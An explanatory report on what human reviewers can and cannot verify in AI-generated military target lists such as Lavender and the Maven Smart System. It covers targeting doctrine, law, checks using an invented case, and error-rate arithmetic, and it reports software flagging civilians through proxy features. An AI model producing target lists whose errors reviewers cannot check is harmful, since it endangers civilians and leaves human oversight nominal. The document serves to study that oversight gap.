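# What a human reviewer can verify in an AI-generated target list

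## How an AI proposal becomes an approved target

A target list is a set of people, places or objects, called entries, that a military proposes to attack. Intelligence staffs used to build such lists mostly by hand, from photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Several militaries now also use decision support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a human. Two of the best known are the Maven Smart System and Lavender. Palantir built the Maven Smart System for the US military to combine data feeds and support targeting. The Israeli military reportedly used Lavender in Gaza to pick out suspected members of armed groups.

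A reviewer then checks the entry and approves it, rejects it or sends it back. The reviewer is not always the commander who orders the strike, and usually works in the middle of a longer chain. What the reviewer can find out about an entry depends a good deal on what others in the chain have already done to it.

### From detection to strike

The process for approving targets is much older than the AI software. Its main public descriptions are the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (second edition, 2021). The two differ in places, and the United States entered a reservation to the NATO text because its own definition of "target" is narrower. Both describe a six-phase cycle in which the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, the forces plan and carry out the mission, and analysts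 assess the result.

Suppose a drone films trucks backing up to a warehouse at night, and software marks two of them as missile carriers, which is called a detection. An analyst who thinks the warehouse is worth attacking nominates it, and target development begins. Staff assemble a target folder that records where the building is, what it is for, how it serves the enemy, and what an attack would achieve. An older version of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, the US standard for this work, prescribes the structure of the electronic folder, with separate annexes for individuals, equipment, organizations and virtual targets, and includes a sample checklist.

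Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence analysts judge whether the intelligence is accurate: whether the coordinates fall on the right building, how old the images are, whether the trucks carried missiles. In validation, staff judge whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom a force may fight. A correctly described hospital passes vetting but fails validation. If analysts miss that a furniture depot has been wrongly described as a missile store, it can pass validation too, because the legal judgment starts from the description they accepted.

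Staff also compare the entry with a no-strike list. In a reservation printed in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany describes the alliance's list as entities that NATO's governing council has designated as protected. Attacking one may break international law or only alliance policy, depending on why the council listed it. The comparison is quick and easy to automate, but it protects only entities listed with the correct coordinates.

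The next step is an estimate of civilian harm, which US forces call a collateral damage estimate. It accounts for the weapon's blast and fragments, the construction of nearby buildings, and how many people are likely to be around at the hour of attack. The calculation relies on an earlier positive identification of the target and does not establish what the target is. If a building identified as a warehouse is actually a bakery, the estimate may count the neighbours correctly but omit the people working inside.

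A military lawyer then advises on whether the attack would be lawful, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but the commander makes the decision. How senior that commander must be usually depends on the rules of engagement and the estimated harm.

Checking continues after approval because the forces that carry out the attack still have to find the target. Allies have differed on when those forces must identify it. Italy's reservation to the 2016 NATO text puts positive identification in the execution phase only for targets that come up during operations.

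AI output can enter this chain at more than one point. The legal scholar Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates two questions that established procedures rarely have to ask about the same target. The first, classification, is whether a person belongs to a class that the force may lawfully attack, such as the members of an armed group. The second, identification, is whether the person at a given location is the one on the list. A soldier who meets a fighter in the field needs to answer only one of these questions. When software classifies people from data long before anyone looks for them, the force must answer both, and a mistake in either can lead it to kill the wrong person.

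### How much time there is

The U.S. Air Force doctrine document *Annex 3-60 Targeting* divides targeting into deliberate and dynamic. Deliberate targeting applies when there is time to add the target to an air tasking order (the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions) or another plan. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff identify or select too late to include in one. The annex warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* makes finer distinctions. Planned targets are either scheduled for a set time or kept on call, and targets of opportunity are either unplanned or unanticipated.

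These definitions depend on the plan's deadline rather than a fixed number of hours. Staff usually have days, and sometimes months, to answer questions about identity, law and civilian harm for a planned target. The US air tasking cycle commonly takes about three days from the commander's guidance to the flights. For a target that appears during operations, staff may have a few hours, and often only minutes, to answer the same questions. Systems such as Maven shorten many of the steps, which their supporters consider a main benefit.

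But a long wait before a strike doesn't necessarily give the reviewer more time for each target. Someone with 300 entries to clear in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, even if no aircraft will take off for three days. Wolf describes the trade-off this way: if operators spend longer on each proposed target, the same number of operators will get through fewer.

### Four kinds of output

Militaries publish few pictures of the screens their reviewers use, and Wolf says the shortage of reliable, detailed accounts is a general obstacle to legal analysis. Outsiders therefore base some of what they say about those screens on how such software generally works and on companies' demonstrations.

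The simplest output is an object marked in an image. A detector trained on labelled pictures draws a box on a satellite photograph or a frame of drone video and attaches a class, such as "tank", often with a confidence score. Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that preceded the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 with roughly this task. The reviewer can examine the same image and disagree with the label, but an image taken from above doesn't show what is inside a warehouse.

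A score for a person is harder to inspect. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a target, as a suspected member of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A second program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked the people on the resulting list and alerted operators when one of them reached home. Wolf, who uses both as illustrations, notes that the factual basis of the report is disputed and does not assume that the military used the systems this way. According to the report, the reviewer sees a name and an indication that the person's rating passed the threshold. It is less clear how much of the data behind the rating appeared on the screen. A rating of 90 also does not mean that nine in ten people with that rating belong to the group, unless someone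 has tested the ratings against cases where the answer is known.

Some systems merge image detections, intercepted signals, location data and existing intelligence records into a ranked list. Public demonstrations suggest that the reviewer typically sees markers on a map and a queue of entries, each with a type, a location and a priority, and sometimes links to the underlying records or a suggested weapon. A rank can be hard to check because it may combine how likely the entry is to be a real target with how much a real one would matter. The warehouse could sit near the top of the queue on weak evidence because a missile store would be important.

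The newest kind is a text summary or justification that a language model writes. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an operator asked a chat assistant which enemy unit was probably nearby, then had it draft three options for attacking the unit. The reviewer reads a few fluent sentences, perhaps with links to reports. The sentences will read equally well whether they are faithful to those reports, leave out one that conflicts with their conclusion, or contain a claim that appears in none of them.

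One entry can include several of these outputs. Software marks the trucks with boxes in drone video and adds the warehouse to a queue, and a language model then writes the paragraph at the top of the folder. A reviewer reading that paragraph may be three steps removed from the footage.

### The duty to verify

The law does not distinguish between these outputs. The central rule, Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are "neither civilians nor civilian objects", do not enjoy special protection (as hospitals do), and are military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The planners and deciders must also verify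 that no other provision of the Protocol forbids the attack.

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, though lawyers dispute how much military disadvantage can excuse a missing check. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers a target's identity as well as its legal status, because careful legal work is useless if a crew attacks the wrong building. His example is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which NATO bombed during the Kosovo war after mistaking it for a different building, without anyone having decided that an embassy was a lawful target. He also cites a summary of the duty from a report, not a judgment, that a committee wrote on the NATO bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under that summary, a commander is expected to set up an effective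 system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on potential targets, and to direct forces to use available technical means to identify them. On that reading, the duty binds whoever builds and staffs the process as well as the person who gives final approval.

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship, are not in military use. Neither article defines how much doubt triggers the presumption. The United Kingdom declared on ratification that it reads the rule on persons as applying only where substantial doubt remains. No treaty sets the level of doubt as a percentage, so whoever sets a threshold on a score like Lavender's is, in effect, also deciding how much doubt to tolerate.

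The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which would bind them in both civil wars and wars between states. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

### Directive 3000.09

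The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels".

Software that only recommends targets can fall under the directive when it is part of a weapon system and outside it when it runs on an analyst's workstation. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which is most naturally read to exclude a program that only compiles a list for humans to read. But the glossary counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritize the selected ones, provided that an operator keeps control of the choice. There is some room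 to argue that the workstation program is covered too, because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes a weapon's "related equipment".

Whether the directive covers a system matters to a reviewer because covered systems must undergo realistic testing, their operators need certified training, and their technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". List-making software outside the directive still falls under the Pentagon's general AI principles of 2020. One of these calls for transparent and auditable methods and data sources, but the principles are much less specific about testing and approval.

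The 2023 directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The memorandum also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems on the same timetable, which might cover recommending software more directly. A week later, a US senator, Gallego (2026), asked the secretary in a letter, among other things, how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by the "targeting recommendations" of decision support systems. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. A limited search of public sources up to early October found no revised text, though one may exist.

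The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill for 2027 on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, in sections that deal with both military AI and autonomous weapons.

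## The difference between a sanity check and verifying the reasoning

People use "verify" for at least four different checks, which can take anywhere from a glance to a week's work. A sanity check quickly tests whether an entry is plausible and free of obvious contradictions. A source check tests whether the data cited for the entry exist, are current and match the entry's description of them. Independent confirmation means finding support for the conclusion in a source that the system did not use. A reasoning check tests whether the step from the data to the conclusion is sound. It covers the features the system used, the weight it gave to each and the threshold it applied.

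An entry can pass one of these and fail another, which is easiest to see by putting a single entry through all of them.

### One invented entry

A decision support system scores Anton, a 34-year-old man, at 87 out of 100 as a member of an armed group. The threshold for proposing someone as a target is 85. The screen lists three reasons: his phone exchanged 41 calls in six weeks with two numbers belonging to known fighters, he has changed address four times in a year, and he shares a chat group with one of the fighters.

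Fourteen months ago, Anton gave the phone to his cousin Marek, who repairs generators, but the phone company's register still lists Anton as the owner. The two fighters are customers of Marek's, and people in Marek's district use the chat group to report when the electricity is on. The system takes a person's address from where the phone spends the night, so the four addresses are places where Marek slept after shelling drove him out of his flat. Neither cousin belongs to the armed group.

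Anton and Marek are made up, but the details of their example come from published accounts. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes the software flagging Gazans who used a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. Human Rights Watch (2024) points to a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. Sariel's list of traits that could raise a person's score includes being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phone or address.

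### What each check finds

The reviewer first checks the entry for anything absurd. Anton is an adult, he is alive, he isn't in custody, and his address exists and is not on the no-strike list. This check takes perhaps twenty seconds and needs only the entry and an alert person. It would stop an entry for a nine-year-old or for a man who died in March, but Anton's entry passes because a 34-year-old man who talks to fighters every day could plausibly be a fighter himself.

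Wolf calls this sort of review a "human plausibility test", in which the operator asks "Does this look right?" He thinks it has no chance of catching a wrong entry unless the operator can see at least some of the data the system used. +972 Magazine's sources described an even narrower check for suspected junior militants, in which the reviewer took about 20 seconds to make sure the person was male, apparently by listening to a voice. Marek's voice would pass this check. The Israeli military denies this account and says an analyst must independently examine every target.

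For a source check, the reviewer opens the records and has to know how to read call data. This takes minutes if the screen links to the records and much longer if another office holds them. Everything the entry cites is real, current and accurately described, including the 41 calls, the chat group and the four addresses. The one bad record is the line in the register that connects the phone to Anton, which the entry doesn't cite as a reason. A careful reviewer might look it up anyway and see that it is three years old. That would be grounds for doubt, though many people keep a phone for three years.

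Source checks do catch other mistakes. +972 Magazine's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged residents whose name and nickname matched an operative's. Comparing a date of birth or an identity number would expose many of those cases in a few minutes.

Independent confirmation catches the mistake about Anton. A drone could watch his house while the phone is in use across town, or an informant who knows the family could mention that Marek has the phone now. This takes hours of drone time or days of waiting for an informant, and the reviewer usually has to ask someone else for either. Where a force has no people on the ground, there may be no informant to ask.

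To check the reasoning, a reviewer must work out why three facts about a phone produce a score of 87. Calls, moves and chat groups are proxy features, traits that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make someone one. Each is weak evidence alone, so systems combine them. In Wolf's invented example with ten features, a person who shows all ten has a 90% probability of belonging to the armed group, and a person who shows only nine has an 80% or 75% probability, depending on which one is missing.

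Adding up features like this works only if they are at least partly independent evidence. Anton's three all come from one handset, so if the register has the wrong name for it, all three are wrong. An analyst who could see how the system combined them might notice that, and might also ask how many people who have never fought changed address four times during a year of shelling. These checks wouldn't reveal who has the phone, but they would show that the score of 87 is much weaker evidence than it seems.

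The features can also be too loose to prove much, even when the data are right. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, imagines a model that looks for males of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Such a model could apply its criteria without error and still give an analyst very little evidence about whether a person is a lawful target. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, says that killing someone on the basis of that output alone would be criminal.

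Reviewers seldom have what they need to check the reasoning. Wolf considers it unlikely that a human could recreate the whole process behind a classification, particularly in the time that military operations allow. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the Lavender article, said in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that the officers did not know how the system had reached its decisions.

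Some of the reasoning also lies in choices people made months before the entry existed. In a 2023 presentation, an Israeli officer described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool learns from a set of people whom the military already suspects, then searches for similar people in the general population, where most of the data are unconfirmed. Its results therefore depend heavily on whom the military put in the first set. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that the data used to train Lavender included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If so, the software learned partly from the calling habits of civilians, and a reviewer could not discover that from the screen for a single entry.

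### The threshold

A reviewer has no correct value to compare the threshold with. Suppose somebody lowers it from 90 to 85 on Tuesday, and Anton is added to the list although nothing about him has changed. An officer told +972 Magazine that on days when Lavender produced no targets above the usual rating, the military attacked people with lower ratings.

Wolf illustrates the trade-off with another hypothetical case. People who match a profile completely have a 99% probability of belonging to the group, but only half of the group's members match it completely, so a force that requires a full match will miss the other half. If it accepts a 90% match, it will find more members but also flag more civilians. A commander has to choose between the two thresholds, and checking Anton's records can't determine which to use.

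A similar distinction has come up in medical research, for AI systems that screen and summarise studies. *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, Frederickson's abstract for a November 2026 conference, separates verification (checking whether the output matches a specified target) from judgment (deciding which target, or which balance of errors, suits the decision). The abstract is a conceptual analysis by a consultant and reports no experiment, but its practical point applies well enough here. Adding a human reviewer to a borderline case doesn't resolve it unless someone has first made the rule and the trade-off explicit.

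### Why rereading the system's data repeats its mistake

Going back over the records the system used is close to useless for checking Anton's entry, although it is the obvious method. The calls took place and the phone did move four times, so every record seems to strengthen the case. A reviewer who spends an hour on those records will probably be just as wrong as one who spends a minute, but more confident.

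Wolf says an operator can catch a wrong entry by reassessing the data the system had or by checking a feature the system has not used. His example of the second is the reported check that a target is male. Checking a new feature catches the system's mistake only if that feature differs between the intended target and the person wrongly listed. Checking sex would not distinguish two male cousins.

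The system itself can supply the link between a person and a phone. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, says that Lavender reportedly gave its users the phone numbers and home addresses of the people it flagged. A reviewer who looks up the listed number, sees that it made the calls and concludes that the flagged person made them is relying on the system for the only disputed fact, which is whether that person was using the phone.

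The problem is older than the current software. In 2014, The Intercept published an account by an unnamed former drone operator for the US military's Joint Special Operations Command, which hunted suspected terrorists partly by tracking their phones. He credited the technique with finding many real militants, but said that some suspects had as many as 16 SIM cards associated with them, that Taliban units mixed their cards in a bag after meetings, and that people unaware they were being tracked lent their phones to friends and children. Drones could locate a phone to within 30 feet but could not show who was holding it.

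According to the same operator, a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but both often involved data from the National Security Agency. In Yemen, signals located the phone, and a drone's camera then watched that spot. This counted as two sources, signals and imagery. If the phone had changed hands, the signals would have led the camera to the wrong man, and the video would have shown what everyone expected, a man with a phone. The National Security Council's spokesperson told The Intercept that its assessments drew on a variety of sources and methods and never on a single piece of information.

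So a reviewer should ask whether a second source would look different if the first were wrong. Video of someone leaving the house where the phone was overnight looks the same whether he is Anton or Marek. A recording of Anton from two years ago, before he gave the phone away, will not match yesterday's call, which reveals the mistake. But if an analyst collected the sample of "Anton's voice" from his supposed phone last month, the sample is actually Marek's voice and will closely match the call.

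Merging more feeds may well make a system more accurate, but it leaves the reviewer with fewer unused sources to check its output against. If the system has already used the informant's report and the drone footage as well as the phone data, the reviewer may have to send someone to collect new information.

The mistake can also continue after approval. If the force looks for Anton by following the phone, it will find Marek, and Marek's return home will trigger the alert that the target has come home. The officer who spoke to +972 Magazine described a related error as common, in which a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the military bombed that person at home with his family. Human Rights Watch concludes more generally that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for a person, since people in war zones change numbers and devices in emergencies.

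### What this reviewer can check, and how fast

The times below are rough, invented figures for an analyst who has ordinary access to intelligence records but cannot see inside the system.

| Time | Check | What it takes | Result for Anton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Sanity check: adult, alive, not in custody, address exists, not on the no-strike list | The entry and an alert reader | Passes |
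| Minutes | Source check: the calls, chat group and addresses are in the records and recent | Access to the records and practice in reading them | Passes, unless the reviewer also looks up the phone's registration and its date |
| Hours, sometimes days | Independent confirmation: whether Anton is where the phone is | A drone, an informant or an old voice recording | Fails, which exposes the mistake |
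| Not at all | Reasoning check: the weights, the training data, how many civilians show the same features | The model, its test results and a data scientist, probably for weeks | Unknown to the reviewer; would show that everything depends on one phone |

Some of these limits come from the screen's design. If it showed the age of the registration beside the phone number, the reviewer could see in five seconds that the registration might be out of date. Other limits are harder to remove, because redesigning the screen wouldn't provide drone surveillance of Anton's house.

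### A right answer and a sound method

The legal question is whether Anton is a lawful target, and a reviewer can answer it without understanding the score. If a patrol photographs him firing a mortar, he is a lawful target however the software produced his name, and the reviewer can ignore the weights and the threshold. Militaries long acted on informants' tips without knowing how the informants' minds worked, provided that someone could check the tips.

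Independent evidence about a person tends to be scarce where a scoring system is most attractive. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that the Israeli military didn't know who Hamas's junior operatives were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. He gave that as the reason for building the system, but it also suggests that reviewers would often have had no separate file to compare an entry with. A reviewer who can't confirm the system's conclusion has to rely on its reasoning, which the reviewer can't check either.

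Sound reasoning can give a wrong answer if it starts from old facts. Anton's score is one example, and estimates of civilian harm could be another. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the figures for. But a program that used them to estimate how many people were in a block could calculate correctly and still be badly wrong, because the figures didn't reflect a decade of growth and weeks of mass displacement.

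Software can also propose correct targets through bad reasoning, which is probably harder to notice. Wolf imagines software trained in a place where the fighters come mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. The software learns to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. Reviewers there may confirm many entries and come to trust it. Then the force moves to a region where the civilians belong to the fighters' ethnic group, and the software starts proposing civilians as targets. The earlier entries were correct, but they weren't evidence that later ones would be.

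A confirmed entry provides good evidence about the person named in it, but very little evidence about the method unless someone chose the confirmed entries to be representative of the rest.

### What review does to a whole list

The discussion so far has covered a single entry, but a commander usually receives a list and wants to know how much of it is wrong. The following arithmetic uses illustrative inputs that don't describe a real system.

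Let e be the error share, the fraction of entries that are not lawful targets. Let d be the detection rate, the fraction of wrong entries that the reviewer rejects, and let r be the wrongful rejection rate, the fraction of correct entries that the reviewer rejects. After review, wrong entries amounting to e(1 − d) of the original list remain, along with correct entries amounting to (1 − e)(1 − r). The error share after review is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

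e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

If 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong, a reviewer who never rejects a correct entry and has a detection rate of 0.1 removes 10 wrong ones. Of the remaining 990, 90 are still wrong, or 9.1%. With a detection rate of 0.6, 40 of the remaining 940 are wrong, or 4.3%. To get the share down to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 91 of the 100 wrong entries.

Rejecting many entries isn't evidence of careful review. If 100 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 30% at random removes about 30 wrong entries and 270 correct ones, so the error rate stays at about 10%. There are fewer wrong entries to attack, which matters to the people named in them, but an approved entry is no more likely to be correct than before.

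The formula also shows how much depends on the list that reaches the reviewer. Halving the error share beforehand, from 10% to 5%, leaves 4.5% wrong even if the reviewer's detection rate is 0.1. That is nearly as good as raising the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.6 on the original list.

Verifying the reasoning also takes much longer than a sanity check. At 20 seconds each, sanity checks on 1,000 entries take 5.6 hours, less than one shift. At 30 minutes each, verifying the reasoning takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. On the generous assumption that the extra time raises the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.6, the force spends about 494 more hours to remove 50 more wrong entries, or almost ten hours for each one. That may be a very good use of the time, given the harm a wrong entry can do, but an officer short of analysts will notice how many hours it takes.

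A force could try to save time by spending 20 seconds on every entry and 30 minutes only on the doubtful ones. With 200 doubtful entries, the total falls to about 106 hours. This works for mistakes that look strange at first sight. Anton's entry doesn't look strange, so it would pass as one of the 800 that nobody looks at again.

Elliott made a rough estimate of this kind for the first days of the Gaza war. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, and he found it implausible that they could review that many targets diligently. His figures imply about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target. That is much longer than 20 seconds, but a lawyer would spend it on the legal questions, not on identifying who was carrying a phone.

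The estimate has several weaknesses. Elliott based the number of lawyers on another author's approximation, and he accepts that the military had probably validated some of the targets before the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the article's comments that not every file needs a lawyer's review, and that a force can train commanders and staff to recognise legal problems themselves. Staffing figures like these can show that a claimed standard of review was impossible, but they are much weaker evidence of what the reviewers actually did.

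### What "90% accurate" can mean

A reviewer most needs to know what share of the people on the list are there by mistake, and may not be able to work that out from a claim that a system is "90% accurate". Suppose a territory has a million residents, of whom 20,000 belong to an armed group. A system correctly classifies 90% of the members and 90% of the non-members, so it flags 18,000 members and 98,000 of the 980,000 other residents. Of the 116,000 people on the list, about 84.5% are not members.

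The 90% figure is accurate, but civilians outnumber members by 49 to 1, so the system's small error rate on civilians adds far more names to the list than its high success rate on members. If the system still found 18,000 members, it could wrongly flag at most 2,000 civilians for nine in ten people on the list to be members. It would have to classify about 99.8% of civilians correctly.

"Accurate" sometimes refers instead to the share of the whole population that the program classifies correctly. This is the least informative measure, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of the residents in this example.

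Technical terms can be ambiguous. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in one passage for the fraction of non-targets that a system wrongly flags, and in another for the fraction of flagged people who are not targets. In the example above, the first is 10% and the second is 84.5%. A commander who hears "a false positive rate of 10%" needs to know whether it means 10% of non-targets or 10% of flagged people.

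The 90% figure that +972 Magazine's sources reported for Lavender came from a hand check of several hundred people the system had already selected, so it corresponds to an error share of about 10% among flagged people. But according to the article, the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force. Counting an affiliated civilian clerk as a correct result would make the error share too low, because a civilian clerk is not a lawful target.

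In the same invented population, suppose reviewers put all 116,000 flagged people through a second test that also correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of non-members, and whose mistakes are independent of the first system's. The second test keeps 16,200 members and 9,800 civilians, so the proportion of members on the list rises from 15.5% to about 62%. If the second test instead relies on the same phone records and makes the same mistakes, all 116,000 people pass again and the proportion stays at 15.5%, even though every entry now has two sources.

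## The case that human review works as part of a larger process

People who defend human review say the officer who approves an entry doesn't need to be able to reconstruct the score behind it, and they don't usually claim that the officer can. Their reason is that other people have already examined the entry. If they are right, the four checks still have to be done, but no single person has to do all of them.

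### What officials and commanders say

In a written reply to the Guardian in 2024, after the first reports about Lavender, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. The IDF called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. It said that under its directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives. It also said that staff assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

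An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues on legal grounds that systems like the Gospel support human judgment rather than replace it. The Gospel is another Israeli program that reportedly proposes targets. According to the article, experts check both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. Its reasons for keeping a person involved include better decisions, public trust and having someone to hold accountable. Articles of War's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) notes that some legal commentators "vigorously defended the systems", while others expected the faster tempo to make verification much harder.

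The IDF's reply is good evidence of what its rules require but weaker evidence of what analysts did in a busy week. It also doesn't make clear what "independent" means. An analyst who rereads the phone records behind Anton's score works independently of the software but relies on the same evidence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims without access to the systems. The Conversation compares the denial with a 2021 newspaper report in which an Israeli intelligence official said the country had won its first "AI war", using machine learning to produce targets. The official was describing an earlier conflict, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other.

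American officials put more emphasis on humans making the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a March video that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He repeated the point at an April briefing, according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

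The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Palantir takes a similar position. Louis Mosley, who runs its European business, told the BBC that responsibility "always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

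All of this may be true, and it matters for deciding whom to blame. But a person can make the final decision on an entry without being able to tell that it is wrong. Supporters of human review therefore also need to explain why the process catches mistakes, and they offer several arguments.

### The Maven Smart System

Most of the American arguments are about the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Much of the other public information comes from the journalist Katrina Manson, author of *Project Maven* (2026).

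The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, by Manson's count, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. Before Maven, an analyst might have had to consult several disconnected systems and printouts from terminals in different places.

Suppose an image-recognition model finds a missile launcher in live drone video. It draws a yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. A user then selects the launcher as a possible target, and the software ranks nearby aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. CSIS bases this sequence on public demonstrations, and a headquarters at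 war may add or skip steps.

Language models came later. They can answer questions and suggest courses of action, as in Palantir's 2023 demonstration, and search for patterns across thousands of detections. The model used so far has been Anthropic's Claude. The administration ordered agencies to stop using it during a contract dispute in 2026, and Anthropic went to court over a related Pentagon designation. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude also ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, some of the material a military lawyer reviews comes from the same system as the target.

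In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure capacity, not the number of strikes or the time spent on each target, which depends on how many people share the work. If 100 reviewers split 5,000 entries over a ten-hour shift, they would have 12 minutes for each entry, while ten reviewers would have just over one. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers.

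The best-known claim about efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco, who interviewed participants and watched one of the exercises, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is about efficiency, and results from practice targets can't be used to estimate how often the cell would have approved an attack on a family's house.

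CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from the fact that people can still validate the labels. Measuring the effect would require comparing the share of errors with and without the system, and no military has published such a comparison.

### One checker among several

The simplest argument for the larger process is that the person who approves an entry is not the only one who checks it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual checks on a fixed military site in Iran, relying on former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign. Central Command has built its target list over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the one or two days before a strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they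 can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

In theory, a series of reviewers can catch most errors even if each one misses more than half. Suppose 100 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and each of three successive reviewers catches 40% of the wrong entries that reach them. The first leaves 60, the second 36 and the third about 22. Together they catch about 78% of the wrong entries, which few individual reviewers could match.

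As with a second test of Lavender-style scores, the extra checks help only if they don't repeat the first check's mistakes. If all three reviewers look up the same outdated record, about 60 wrong entries will probably remain, so the real number is presumably between 22 and 60.

From Albergotti's account, the process also seems to have the most layers for the targets the software helps with least. The long sequence applies to deliberate targets, but he writes that the military's AI is mostly designed to help with unknown or moving ones. Those turn up too late for years of file-keeping, and perhaps too late for a second look.

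### Relying on staff

Commanders have long approved work that they did not redo. A general who orders an attack on a warehouse usually hasn't counted the trucks in the photographs or met the informant, yet the approval still means something. Supporters of human review argue that the same standard should apply when software does part of the staff work.

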